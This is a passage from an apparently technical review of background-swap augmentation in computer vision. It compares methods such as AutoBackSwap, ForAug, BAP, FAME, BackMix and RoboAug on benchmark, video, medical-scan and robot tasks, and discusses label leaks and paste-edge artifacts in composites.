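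Among the trained methods, AutoBackSwap did best on four of the six tasks, though on one of those it led by only 0.2 points. On the easiest one-to-one task, its worst-group accuracy was no better than ordinary training's, although its average accuracy was higher (95.8% against 93.3%). On the hardest many-to-many task, it was 2.4 points behind the method of Chang and colleagues, but its results varied by 6.6 points between runs.

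The two methods are closer here than on Waterbirds. Chang and colleagues' method had the advantage of full SAM 3 masks, which are more precise than the coarse ones AutoBackSwap took from its detector.

Spurious Vehicles has the same many-to-many design, with sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in cities, on highways, in the countryside and off-road. Roder and Schweighofer generated its 4,096 pictures with the text-to-image model FLUX.1. Ordinary training reached 9.5% accuracy in the worst group and 37.9% on average. DFR, AFR, Group DRO and CORAL all stayed below 10% in the worst group. These worst-group scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the backgrounds were misleading the networks. AutoBackSwap and the method of Chang and colleagues both scored between 87% and 88%.

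### General-purpose models

A model that never trains on the biased images can't learn their particular shortcut. CLIP and Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, both beat every method trained on those images on three of the Spawrious tasks. Roder and Schweighofer attribute these results to the many dog pictures in such models' training data.

On Waterbirds, however, CLIP reached only 31.5% in the worst group, even lower than SAM 3. Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% in the worst group and 86.5% on average. Its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background, and it did much worse without that instruction.

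The class names may explain part of this difference. "Waterbird" suggests a habitat as well as a bird, so CLIP may match the word to a lake as easily as to a gull, while "corgi" describes only the dog. Using species names would make the comparison fairer. The Qwen3-VL model dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### What the synthetic benchmarks leave open

The Waterbirds test images are composites, much like AutoBackSwap's training images. The Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles pictures are a better test in one respect, because the generator made each picture as a whole, without cutting or pasting. Networks trained on pasted cut-outs still did well on them. But these pictures are still synthetic, and the vehicle prompts kept the framing and viewpoint consistent.

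None of the three benchmarks measures how much a background swap reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs. The Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles tests include only changed combinations of object and background, so relying on the usual scene doesn't help a network. In Waterbirds, half the test images have unusual backgrounds, a far larger share than in the training data.

This choice of test images can reverse a ranking. Roder and Schweighofer average over the evenly split test set, where DFR scores 94.3% and ordinary training 93.6%. Kirichenko and colleagues weight the four groups by their frequency in the training data, which puts ordinary training ahead, at 98.1% to 94.2%. Roder and Schweighofer don't report this weighted average for AutoBackSwap.

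### ForAug on ordinary ImageNet photographs

Nauen and colleagues ran the largest test on real photographs, training ten networks on ImageNet with and without ForAug. Three of these, the DeiT models, have the same designs as the ViT models but were trained with a stronger set of standard augmentations.

| Network | Without ForAug | With ForAug | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.1 | 81.4 | +2.3 |
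| ViT-B | 77.6 | 81.1 | +3.5 |
| ViT-L | 75.3 | 79.8 | +4.5 |
| DeiT-S | 80.1 | 80.0 | −0.1 |
| DeiT-B | 81.9 | 81.9 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-L | 79.3 | 82.4 | +3.1 |
| Swin-Ti | 77.9 | 79.7 | +1.8 |
| Swin-S | 79.4 | 80.6 | +1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3 | 78.8 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 80.4 | +1.0 |

Mixing in composites therefore didn't meaningfully lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, and usually raised it. But the benefit depends on the rest of the training recipe. ForAug raised ViT-S's accuracy by 3.8 points when used with only basic augmentation, but didn't raise it when the recipe also included MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice pairs of images. For small networks, ForAug seems to provide much of the same variety as these older techniques. Large networks, which overfit more easily, still gained accuracy from ForAug when trained with MixUp and CutMix.

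ForAug also improved later training on specialised datasets. After ImageNet training with ForAug, ViT-B reached 79.0% accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types, up from 71.7%, although the aircraft training used no composites. Most aircraft appear against similar skies and runways, so the gain probably comes more from better recognition of the objects than from less reliance on backgrounds.

### Harder photographs and unusual places

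ForAug's largest gains came on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose by up to 19 points. ImageNet-A contains unedited photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Across several such test sets, the ViT, Swin and ResNet models gained roughly 2 to 19 points. DeiT-S did not see these gains, and its accuracy fell slightly on several of the sets.

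These tests are only indirect evidence about backgrounds. An ImageNet-A photograph may be hard because of the scene, or because the object is small, partly hidden or in an odd position. ImageNet-R mainly changes the style of the picture. When Kirichenko and colleagues reduced background reliance by retraining the last layer on composites, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose only a little, which they attributed to this difference in style. A large gain on ImageNet-R is therefore probably due to something other than reduced background reliance.

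CounterAnimal is a more direct test of background reliance. Its photographs come from the nature app iNaturalist, and its creators filtered out poor or ambiguous ones by hand, according to *SwordBench*. Nauen and colleagues found that ForAug narrowed the accuracy gap between animals in common and uncommon surroundings.

A smaller difference in accuracy between the common and uncommon photographs is encouraging, but a general improvement in recognition can have the same effect. Suppose a network classifies 80% of the common photographs correctly and 60% of the uncommon ones. If better training removes a quarter of the errors in each set, the scores become 85% and 70%, and the difference shrinks from 20 points to 15, even though the network may be using the background as much as before.

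### How much of ForAug's gain comes from the background

ForAug changes an object's size and position as well as its background, and each of these changes could help on difficult photographs. The results allow a rough separation of their effects on ordinary ImageNet, but not on ImageNet-A or CounterAnimal. For ViT-S, less than a third of the ImageNet gain came from switching from same-class to any-class backgrounds, the step that breaks the link between background and label.

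Nauen and colleagues also measured background reliance by dividing accuracy on composites with backgrounds from any class by accuracy on composites with backgrounds from the object's own class. A network that ignores the background should have a ratio of 1. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.79 after ordinary training and between 0.99 and 1.00 after training with ForAug. They concluded that networks trained with ForAug classify images by the foreground alone.

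That conclusion is too strong, because the test composites were made by the same procedure as the training composites. Fatima and colleagues used a different procedure, with rectangular cut-outs, for their *Corner Cases* images. The table, calculated from the accuracies that Nauen and colleagues published, shows how many points of accuracy each network loses when a centred object moves from its own background to a random one.

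| Network | Training | Object fills 1/4 | Object fills 9/64 | Object fills 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Without ForAug | 15.7 | 25.5 | 30.2 |
| ViT-S | With ForAug | 9.7 | 18.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-L | Without ForAug | 19.7 | 21.4 | 18.0 |
| ViT-L | With ForAug | 10.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| DeiT-S | Without ForAug | 14.5 | 25.7 | 33.2 |
| DeiT-S | With ForAug | 10.9 | 20.5 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-101 | Without ForAug | 17.4 | 23.8 | 27.4 |
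| ResNet-101 | With ForAug | 15.0 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Random backgrounds usually lower accuracy less after this training, but much of the drop remains. For ViT-S with small objects, accuracy on random backgrounds rises from 10.3% to 22.7%, compared with 49.4% on the objects' own backgrounds. The drop for the ResNet hardly changes. Some of the remaining drop may come from the rectangles, which are more conspicuous on a background that doesn't match.

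The DeiT-S results are the clearest evidence that ForAug itself reduces background reliance, because better general recognition can't easily explain them. Training with ForAug raised the model's accuracy on centred objects against random backgrounds by 2.4 to 4.4 points, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't improve, and its accuracy on objects with their own backgrounds stayed the same or fell slightly.

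Results from saliency maps are less consistent. Nauen and colleagues divided the object's share of importance by its share of the image area, so that 1 means no preference for the object. With Grad-CAM, ForAug raised this ratio from 1.2 to 2.3 for ViT-S but lowered it from 0.9 to 0.7 for Swin-Ti. With integrated gradients, another saliency method, the ratio for Swin-Ti rose from 2.5 to 4.8.

### Natural photographs with a perfect correlation

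In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas test composites on natural photographs under harsher conditions. Their method, BAP, trains an image encoder such as CLIP's before it sees the biased task. A frozen copy of the encoder describes one object on K random backgrounds, and the average of these descriptions becomes the object's target, or anchor:

a = z̄ / ‖z̄‖, where z̄ = (1/K) Σₖ f*(xₖ).

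Here f* is the frozen encoder, with each description scaled to length 1, and xₖ is the object on background k. The method relies on an approximate property of such encoders, that the description of a scene is close to the sum of an object part and a background part. Averaging keeps the object part and turns the background part into a general average that is the same for every class. The encoder f then trains on new composites x̂ with the loss

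1 − cos(f(x̂), a),

which is lowest when its description of the object is the same on every background.

A linear classifier then learns the task from the encoder's outputs, on data where every background matches its label. Zaazou and Thomas compared BAP with a control trained on the same composites but with class labels and the ordinary loss. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds without counterexamples.

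| Encoder training | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No composites | 24.5 | 21.9 |
| Composites, ordinary loss | 71.4 | 76.8 |
| BAP | 91.8 | 92.7 |

The composites alone account for most of the improvement. The control probably performs worse than BAP because its encoder still passes on some background information, which the linear classifier can learn to use again from the biased data. AutoBackSwap avoids this problem by training the whole classifier on composites.

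The photographs in CounterAnimal and NICO++, a collection of objects in varied settings, are a better test of whether this holds in real scenes. For both pairs of birds from CounterAnimal, BAP raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders and did clearly better than the control. In one NICO++ task, every car in the training data was on grass and every truck was on water. BAP raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on this task by 30 points, even though BAP's composites contained no trucks.

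Another experiment in the same paper shows that high accuracy on composites doesn't guarantee high accuracy on photographs. Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random targets, one for each class. The encoder's worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on synthetic images, but it fell as low as 11.7% on natural photographs. The encoder had learned to ignore the backgrounds of composites but had lost much of its ability to recognize real objects.

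### When ignoring the background costs accuracy

A background that is spurious in one setting can be useful in another. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use context, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. They estimated that their network trained on ImageNet-9 photographs needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly, and that the background caused it to misclassify only about 3%.

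The 35% is probably too high. It counts images that the network classified correctly in the original photograph but got wrong when the object was on a random background, and some of those errors come from the cutting and pasting. Accuracy fell by 12.2 points when the new background came from the right class and by 32.4 points when it came from a random class. The difference, about 20 points, is a better estimate of how much the right kind of background contributed to accuracy.

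Whether to give up this help depends on how often the usual scene will be present. Suppose training on composites costs C points on images with the usual backgrounds and gains G points on the others. If s is the share of images with the usual backgrounds, ordinary training is more accurate on average only when sC is larger than (1 − s)G, or

s > G / (G + C).

In the Waterbirds experiment by Chang and colleagues, the best combination had a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of 14.5, so the break-even share is 80%. For the two networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on equal amounts of data, the loss was 12.7 points and the gain was 18.0, so the break-even share is 59%. A phone app that sorts holiday pictures may well be above these levels. A classifier for stray animals on roads probably isn't, and its errors on unusual scenes may matter more than its average accuracy.

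If the composites don't reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, as in most of the ForAug results, training on a mix of composites and originals is worthwhile even for a user who mainly works with familiar scenes. But composites can also fail to help with unfamiliar scenes. With the camera traps, a plain background swap brought almost no gain at new locations.

Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that BAP deliberately makes the encoder worse at recognising scenes. This doesn't matter if the encoder only has to tell cars from trucks, but a photo library that also lets people search for beaches would need to keep the original encoder as well.

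## Background swaps in self-supervised learning, video, medical imaging and robotics

Backgrounds can also mislead networks trained for tasks other than classifying objects. In self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, the background can help a network match two crops from the same photograph. In a video, the background can reveal the action, and in a medical scan, the background may be text next to the image. Robots have a different problem, because people often record all of a robot's training examples in one room.

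### Self-supervised learning

Like ContraCAM, many self-supervised methods train a network to give similar descriptions of two views of each photograph, such as two random crops. MoCo-v2, a common method of this kind, also compares each view with views of other photographs. Its loss for one view is

−ln [exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ))],

where q is the network's description of the first view, k⁺ describes the second view, each k⁻ describes a view of another photograph, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as q becomes more similar to k⁺ than to the others.

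Two crops of a photo of a duck on a lake usually both contain water, so a network can match them without learning anything about ducks. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) prevent this by sometimes giving each crop a background from another photo, so that the two crops share only the duck.

For MoCo-v2, they also add a comparison picture that keeps the first view's background but replaces the duck with a piece of another photograph. A network that relies on the water would produce much the same output for this picture as for the first view, which raises the loss. The comparison picture serves a similar purpose to the object-removed images of Chang and colleagues, but needs no label.

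The table shows what each step adds to accuracy. Ryali and colleagues measured accuracy by freezing the trained network and fitting a linear classifier to the features it extracted from unedited ImageNet photographs.

| Edit during MoCo-v2 training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| New background in the first view | 68.3 |
| New background in both views | 69.1 |
| The same, plus the comparison picture | 69.7 |

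Each view had a 10% chance of a new background, so about 81% of the pairs kept the original background in both views. The masks came from a detector trained on hand-drawn outlines. The full method still reached 69.5% with a detector trained without human labels.

Plain grey backgrounds did as well as random ones when both views could have them (69.3%), but for a different reason. MoCo-v2 reuses its second views as comparison pictures for later photographs, so grey backgrounds appear behind many objects and the network can't use them to tell the objects apart. When only the first view could be grey, accuracy was 67.8%, hardly better than without any edit.

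Ryali and colleagues also tested BYOL and SwAV, two self-supervised methods that don't use comparison pictures. For these, they only replaced backgrounds at random. The next table gives the ImageNet-9 results, all for ResNet-50 networks.

| Method | Background swaps | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | No | 81.8 | 70.7 | 11.1 |
| MoCo-v2 | Yes | 87.9 | 84.1 | 3.8 |
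| BYOL | No | 86.2 | 79.6 | 6.6 |
| BYOL | Yes | 90.1 | 85.5 | 4.6 |
| SwAV | No | 82.2 | 71.3 | 10.9 |
| SwAV | Yes | 86.3 | 77.0 | 9.3 |

The gap shrank by 7.3 points for MoCo-v2 but by only about 2 points for the other methods. Much of the difference may come from the comparison picture, which directly penalises reliance on the background. Longer training does not replace swaps. BYOL's gap grew to 9.1 points after 1,000 epochs without swaps, compared with 4.4 points with them.

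These swaps use tiled backgrounds, as ImageNet-9 does, which may have made the ImageNet-9 test easier. But accuracy also rose on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds, viewpoints and object orientations. MoCo-v2's accuracy there rose from 14.4% to 18.2%, although ObjectNet doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

Swaps didn't help in ordinary training with labels. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet stayed between 76.4% and 76.6% when up to 30% of the images had new backgrounds, and fell to about 76% when half of them did. These figures measure accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the network may still have relied less on backgrounds. ForAug's gain was also small for ResNet-50. Swaps didn't improve RotNet, a self-supervised method in which the network predicts how far a picture has been rotated. Ryali and colleagues suspect that swaps help most when training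 compares images, because the background then offers an easy way to match them.

As with BAP, background swaps made the networks worse at recognising scenes. On Places-205, a scene dataset, accuracy fell from 28.7% to 25.8% for MoCo-v2 and from 44.5% to 42.1% for BYOL. Ryali and colleagues suggest training a shared network with two outputs, only one of which learns to ignore backgrounds.

Like DINOv2, other newer self-supervised networks have a background gap. *Learning from Memory* (2024) reports 89.7% on Mixed-Same and 81.9% on Mixed-Rand for iBOT, a self-supervised vision transformer, and 90.2% and 83.0% for its own method. Neither uses background swaps. Both do better than the older MoCo-v2 network with swaps when the background matches, but worse when it is random.

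### Video: the scene and the actor

Action recognition means naming what people do in a video, and the scene is often enough to guess the action. Someone on a golf course, for example, is probably swinging a club. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations in the Background*, mention a network that reached 83.0% accuracy on UCF101, a video dataset covering 101 human actions, using only three frames per video, which contain little information about movement.

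Self-supervised training can increase this reliance on the scene. It often treats two clips from the same video as two views to match, and the clips usually have nearly the same background but different movements. *Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a diver who stands on the springboard in one clip and takes off in the other. The background fills more than three-quarters of the picture and hardly changes, so it is easier to match than the dive.

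Their method, FAME, pastes the moving part of a clip onto the background of another video. It finds the moving part without a trained detector, by first measuring how much each pixel changes from frame to frame:

S(i, j) = 1/(T − 1) Σₜ |Xₜ₊₁(i, j) − Xₜ(i, j)|,

where Xₜ is frame t and T is the number of frames. The differences are added up over the three colour channels.

S is highest at the edges of moving objects, so FAME uses colour to find the rest. It counts how often each colour x appears in the half of the picture that changes most (F) and in the tenth that changes least (B), then calculates

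P(F | x) = P(x | F) / (P(x | F) + P(x | B)).

For example, if the red of a swimsuit makes up 3% of F and 1% of B, every pixel of that red gets a score of 0.75. FAME keeps the highest-scoring half of the pixels and uses the same mask for the whole clip. This works badly when the camera moves or when the person and the scene have similar colours.

The new background keeps any movement it contains. Ding and colleagues warn that if every new background were still, the network could learn to detect where pixels move rather than what the movement is.

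They trained a network on UCF101 without labels, then fine-tuned it with labels on UCF101 and on HMDB51, another set of action videos.

| New background | UCF101 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 45.5 |
| From another moment in the same video | 77.4 | 47.6 |
| From another video | 81.2 | 52.6 |

Most of the gain came from changing the scene, since using backgrounds from the same video involves the same cutting and pasting but adds little new scenery. But actions in the test videos happen in their usual places, so these accuracies don't show which cues the network used.

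Li and colleagues built two tests of whether a network relies on movement to recognise actions in video. SCUBA videos show the original moving actor on a new still background, which may be a photograph, a generated picture or a pattern of stripes. SCUFO videos repeat a single frame of a SCUBA video, so they contain neither the original scene nor any movement, and a network can recognise the action only from things like clothing and equipment. A network that relies on movement should do well on SCUBA and badly on SCUFO.

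The table shows results averaged over three training runs on HMDB51 with a video transformer. ActorCutMix is another background-swapping method, which cuts out the human actors. The last column counts videos that the network classified correctly in SCUBA but not in SCUFO.

| Training | Ordinary videos | SCUBA | SCUFO | SCUBA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 27.8 |
| ActorCutMix | 74.1 | 46.8 | 22.1 | 28.1 |
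| FAME | 73.8 | 51.4 | 26.9 | 29.7 |
| StillMix | 74.8 | 51.8 | 13.4 | 40.3 |

FAME raised accuracy on SCUBA by 7.5 points, but only 1.8 of these came from videos that the network couldn't also classify from a still frame. Removing the scene therefore left other static cues in place, such as a swimmer's swimsuit, which stays with the swimmer in every composite. The network seems to have relied on these cues more. Part of the rise on SCUFO may also come from the network's greater familiarity with pasted actors.

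Accuracy on SCUFO doesn't always rise. With a convolutional network on UCF101, FAME raised accuracy on SCUBA from 25.6% to 35.7% and lowered it on SCUFO from 4.2% to 3.7%.

StillMix, the method of Li and colleagues, reduces both kinds of static cue without cutting anything out. It first trains an image classifier to predict the action from single frames, then collects the frames on which this classifier is most confident. During training, it blends one of these frames, z, into every frame xₜ of a randomly chosen video:

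x̃ₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)z.

The video keeps its label, and λ varies at random. A frame of a swimmer in a pool can appear faintly over a video of someone playing the guitar, so neither the pool nor the swimsuit predicts the label. Training the image classifier adds about 8% to the training time.

Li and colleagues found a smaller benefit on real videos of actions in rare scenes, taken from the ARAS dataset. The video transformer's accuracy was 60.2% with ordinary training, 60.4% with FAME, 61.2% with ActorCutMix and 62.5% with StillMix. With the convolutional network, both background swaps did slightly worse than ordinary training. Each figure comes from a single run, so there is little evidence that swaps help with real videos of actions in rare scenes.

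### Echocardiography: text outside the scan

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound video of the heart. The scan fills a triangle or trapezoid called the sector, and the black area around it contains text about the patient and the recording. Software that analyses these videos first has to identify the view, the angle from which the scan shows the heart. The text can differ between views in ways that depend on the machine, its software or the operator, so a classifier can learn to identify the view from the text.

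To address this problem, Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) developed a background swap called BackMix, which is unrelated to the open-set recognition method of the same name. It cuts out the sector and pastes it onto the surroundings of another scan. As Roder and Schweighofer point out, infilling is trivial here because the hole can be black.

Bransby and colleagues trained a small ResNet on 14,569 frames of four views from one hospital in Boston. They tested it on other patients from that hospital and on healthy volunteers from 18 sites in 15 countries.

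| Area outside the sector in training | Same hospital | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.7 | 88.7 |
| Black | 96.2 | 89.8 |
| Random noise | 95.5 | 89.3 |
| Shuffled pixels | 96.6 | 89.9 |
| From another scan (BackMix) | 96.9 | 92.4 |

BackMix removed about a third of the errors at the other sites but scored 0.8 points lower at the original hospital, where the text is a useful clue. Replacing the surroundings with black or noise helped less, which Bransby and colleagues attribute to the images looking too different from real scans. Kwon and colleagues' feature-mixing method, which needs no masks, reached only 88.0% at the other sites.

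The classifier needs no masks after training. The usual alternative is to black out everything outside the sector in each new scan, which takes extra computation and sometimes fails.

Training doesn't require many masks, either. Bransby and colleagues applied BackMix to a random fraction f of the training frames and left the others unchanged. The table gives the number of frames for each fraction.

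| Frames with masks | Share of training set | Accuracy at other sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7 |
| About 146 | 1% | 90.3 |
| About 728 | 5% | 90.8 |
| About 1,457 | 10% | 90.4 |
| About 2,914 | 20% | 91.2 |
| 14,569 | 100% | 92.4 |

The first 146 masks gave more than 40% of the full gain. The small differences between 1%, 5% and 10% of the frames probably don't mean much, because choosing a different 5% changed accuracy by about half a point.

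Giving the composites more weight makes up for some of the missing masks. The loss on each composite is multiplied by 1 + λ(1 − f) and the loss on every other frame by 1 − λf, which keeps the average weight at 1. With f = 0.05 and λ = 1, a composite has a weight of 1.95 and an ordinary frame 0.95. The weighting raised accuracy from 90.8% to 91.4%.

An echocardiogram suits background swaps unusually well. The sector has a simple shape, and nothing outside it helps to identify the view medically.

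### Robots in new rooms

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images into movements. It often learns by imitating recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. If all the recordings come from one room, the background is the same whatever the robot does, so the policy can't use it to predict the right movement the way a classifier can use grass to predict a cow. The main problem is that the policy has never seen another background and may fail when the background changes, so replacing it during training helps mostly by adding variety.

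Teoh, Patidar and colleagues (2024), in *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation*, avoided the need for segmentation by recording in front of a green screen and using software to replace everything green. One version of their method, GreenAug, inserts random textures, and another inserts generated rooms. A third trains a second network to find the background and black it out, both in training and when the robot is working.

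They tested eight tasks, such as opening a drawer and stacking cups, with 50 recordings per task. The success rates are averages over three rooms that weren't in the training data.

| Training images | Success in new rooms |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% |
| Colour changes and small shifts | 70% |
| Generated backgrounds, automatic masks | 75% |
| Generated backgrounds, green screen | 77% |
| Random textures, green screen | 91% |
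| Background blacked out | 58% |

Blacking out the background hardly helped, because the masks often failed in new rooms and the policy then received images unlike any it had trained on. As with the heart scans, training the network to handle any background worked better than removing the background after training.

The variety of the backgrounds mattered more than their realism. In a further test on two tasks, the success rate was 48% without new backgrounds, 65% with solid colours, 66% with computer-generated noise and 87% with a set of varied textures. Random textures also take only 0.009 seconds per frame, compared with 0.88 for generated rooms.

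The same method can change the object's appearance. Teoh and colleagues trained a robot to pick up a green cup, then used the green colour to change how the cup looked. With random textures, success on a soft toy rose from 0% to 84%, but success on other cups fell from 95% to 83%. They think such strong changes confuse the policy about the object's shape.

Because green screens aren't practical everywhere, *RoboEngine* (Yuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation model instead. Existing models were too inaccurate, so the team fine-tuned one on pictures of robots. A diffusion model then paints a background that fits the robot and the objects, for example by putting a table under a towel.

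They recorded two tasks in a single scene and tested them in six new ones, with eight attempts per scene. The table gives the number of completed attempts, calculated from the published percentages.

| New background | Towel folded (of 32) | Mouse placed on pad (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Random textures | 20 | 4 |
| Random ImageNet photographs | 20 | 3 |
| Generated without regard to the objects | 20 | 3 |
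| RoboEngine | 22 | 7 |

Every method that replaced the full background did far better than no replacement. RoboEngine's lead over random textures is much less certain because it is a difference of five completed attempts out of 48. Yuan and colleagues recommend textures or ImageNet photographs when computing power is limited.

This small lead doesn't seriously contradict the GreenAug results, where textures clearly beat generated rooms. Teoh and colleagues used wrist-mounted cameras, and their generative models had trouble with those close-up views. Yuan and colleagues used one camera with a side view.

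Mixing in the originals, which was essential for ForAug, made no clear difference here. For towel folding, training on 50 original and 50 edited recordings worked no better than training on 100 edited ones. That may be because the robot's original room, unlike an object's usual scene, provides no useful context.

In *RoboAug*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced the labelling to boxes in one frame per task. Their system finds similar objects in the other recordings, and SAM 2 turns the boxes into masks and follows the objects through each video. If a mask misses the object, the edited recording may teach the robot to grasp at empty space. SAM 3 and other general models often failed on these pictures, although the comparison favours RoboAug because it has a labelled example of each object.

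RoboAug pastes the robot and the objects onto generated pictures, mostly of wooden and stone surfaces. It also adds a loss that trains the network to represent the same object similarly in different images. Wang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations per task, added 250 edited ones and tested three robots on five tasks each. The tests combined new backgrounds with new lighting and unrelated objects on the table. GenAug, an earlier method, also generates new backgrounds.

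| Robot | No new backgrounds | GenAug | RoboAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-5e (one arm) | 9% | 31% | 47% |
| AgileX (two arms) | 16% | 34% | 60% |
| Tian Gong 2.0 (humanoid) | 19% | 42% | 67% |

Most of the improvement comes from the composites. On three of the tasks, average success was 13% with neither part of the method, 21% with only the extra loss, 46% with only the composites and 56% with both. In another test on two tasks, perfect masks raised success from 68% to 75%, so better masks could help further.

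Background swaps can still help after large-scale pretraining. Wang and colleagues also tested π₀, a policy pretrained on a large robot dataset. RoboAug raised π₀'s success rate from 25% to 60% at collecting a ball and from 30% to 65% at heating bread.

RoboEngine and RoboAug generate backgrounds for individual frames, so the scenery can change from one frame to the next. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a policy that takes only one frame at a time as input. A policy that tracks movement across frames would probably need a background that stays consistent throughout the recording.

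## New cues that composites introduce, and how to test for them

Swapping backgrounds breaks the misleading link between background and class, but it can create or strengthen other misleading links. Composites may contain a label leak, an artifact that predicts the class. For example, if cut-out cows keep a rim of grass and cut-out camels keep a rim of sand, a network can classify the animals by the rim.

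An artifact can also be unrelated to the class but missing from real photographs. The network then trains on images with the artifact and has to classify images without it.

Even flawless composites may make the network rely more on another misleading cue that stays with the object, such as a watermark printed across it, because the background is no longer useful.

### Why a seam in every composite isn't a shortcut

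Suppose every cut-out has a thin bright outline, whatever its class. If A is the presence of the outline and Y is the class, then P(Y | A) = P(Y). The outline doesn't make "cow" any more likely, so ordinary training can't lower the loss by treating it as evidence for a class.

The outline left by pasting shows where the object is, even though it doesn't predict the label. A network could learn to find the object by its outline and then classify whatever is inside. That would work on every composite but fail on photographs, which have no such outline.

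Mixing in original photographs, which greatly improved ForAug's accuracy, makes this strategy less useful, but it also lets a network use the seam to recognize composites and ignore the background only in those. Suppose half the training images are photographs in which 95% of the cows are on grass, and the other half are composites with random backgrounds. A network can get a lower loss by using the grass only when there is no seam than by always ignoring it. That network would pass every test on similar composites but could still misclassify a cow in a real photograph of a beach.

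Some of ForAug's results fit this pattern. Random backgrounds hardly affected the trained networks on ForAug's own composites, but still affected them on the *Corner Cases* images. The *Corner Cases* images are also composites, so these results don't show how the networks behave on photographs.

### Testing for label leaks

Xiao and colleagues tested for leaks with networks that couldn't learn a link between whole backgrounds and labels. They trained one network on objects on black backgrounds and another on Mixed-Rand composites, then tested both on pictures with the object removed. Without a leak, both should score about 11%, the same as guessing. The last row of the table shows networks that were each trained and tested on images with the object removed in the same way.

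| Training images | Outline filled with black | Box filled with black | Box filled with tiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on black | 27.9 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| Mixed-Rand composites | 26.7 | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| Same edit as in the test | 70.9 | 54.3 | 50.3 |

When a box covers the object, the leak is smaller after training on Mixed-Rand composites. Xiao and colleagues suggest that object size is harder for networks to measure in those images. Traces of the old background around the cut-outs may also contribute, since they stand out more against black.

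An object's outline gives a classifier more information than its bounding box does. The Mixed-Rand network was right on 26.7% of the images with an object-shaped hole, 11.4 points more than with a black box. That network hardly uses scenery, so most of the difference probably comes from the shape of the hole. The networks in the last row also did much better with outlines, although an object-shaped hole leaves more of the scenery visible.

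In a background swap, choosing the donor image at random makes both the shape of the hole and the quality of the fill uninformative about the label. If donors always come from the object's own class, the hole's shape reveals the label. In a two-class task such as cats versus dogs, taking donors only from the other class reveals it just as clearly, because a dog-shaped hole always means the pasted object is a cat.

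Pairing objects with random backgrounds doesn't remove cues that come with the cut-out, such as the object's size or the rim of old background left by a slightly oversized mask. ForAug's sizing rules weaken the link between size and class but don't remove it, because the pasted size still depends partly on how large the object was in its original photograph.

Mask errors can leak the label if they differ between classes. ForAug's masks for busbies, for example, often include the wearer. If people outlined the rare classes by hand and a model outlined the rest, the two groups would have different edges. Using the same masking procedure for every class avoids that difference.

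### Paste edges

Most of the evidence on paste edges comes from object detection. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017) trained a detector to find particular products, such as one brand of cereal. It pasted the products onto photographs of indoor scenes and tested the detector on real photographs of kitchens.

| Blending in training | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
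| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 |
| Several kinds | 72.4 |
| Several kinds, applied to copies of the same scene | 73.7 |

Poisson blending smooths the object's edge and adjusts its lighting to the new scene. Used alone, it gave worse results than no blending, and for one brand of rice the score fell from 57.7 to 20.7. *DeePaste* (2021) points out that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object, and instead uses inpainting to fill the border between object and background.

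Combining several kinds of blending helped more than using any one of them. In the last row of the table, the detector trained on several copies of each scene that differed only in their blending, which should make it less likely to rely on the edges of pasted objects. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) reports a similar pattern. Plain pasting did worst, three other kinds of blending did better by similar amounts, and all four together did best.

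Ghiasi and colleagues found that smoothing the edges of pasted objects made no difference on COCO. Average precision was 50.0 for boxes and 43.7 for outlines either way. ForAug blurs the edge of each mask by a random amount, and Nauen and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.1 points. On TinyImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 70.0% for ViT-Ti and from 75.7% to 75.5% for ViT-S. These changes are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller.

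The difference probably depends on what a paste edge predicts. In the product experiment, every object the detector had to find was a cut-out, so it could find objects by looking for paste edges. The COCO images also contained their original objects, which had no paste edges, so a detector that relied on edges would have missed them. In ForAug, the task is to name the class, and composites of every class have edges, so an edge alone doesn't indicate the class.

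Another result from Dwibedi and colleagues fits this explanation. Adding distractors, which are pasted objects that the detector should ignore, raised average precision from 73.7 to 76.2. With distractors, a paste edge no longer guarantees a target object. But distractors also make the scenes more cluttered, like real kitchens, which could help for other reasons.

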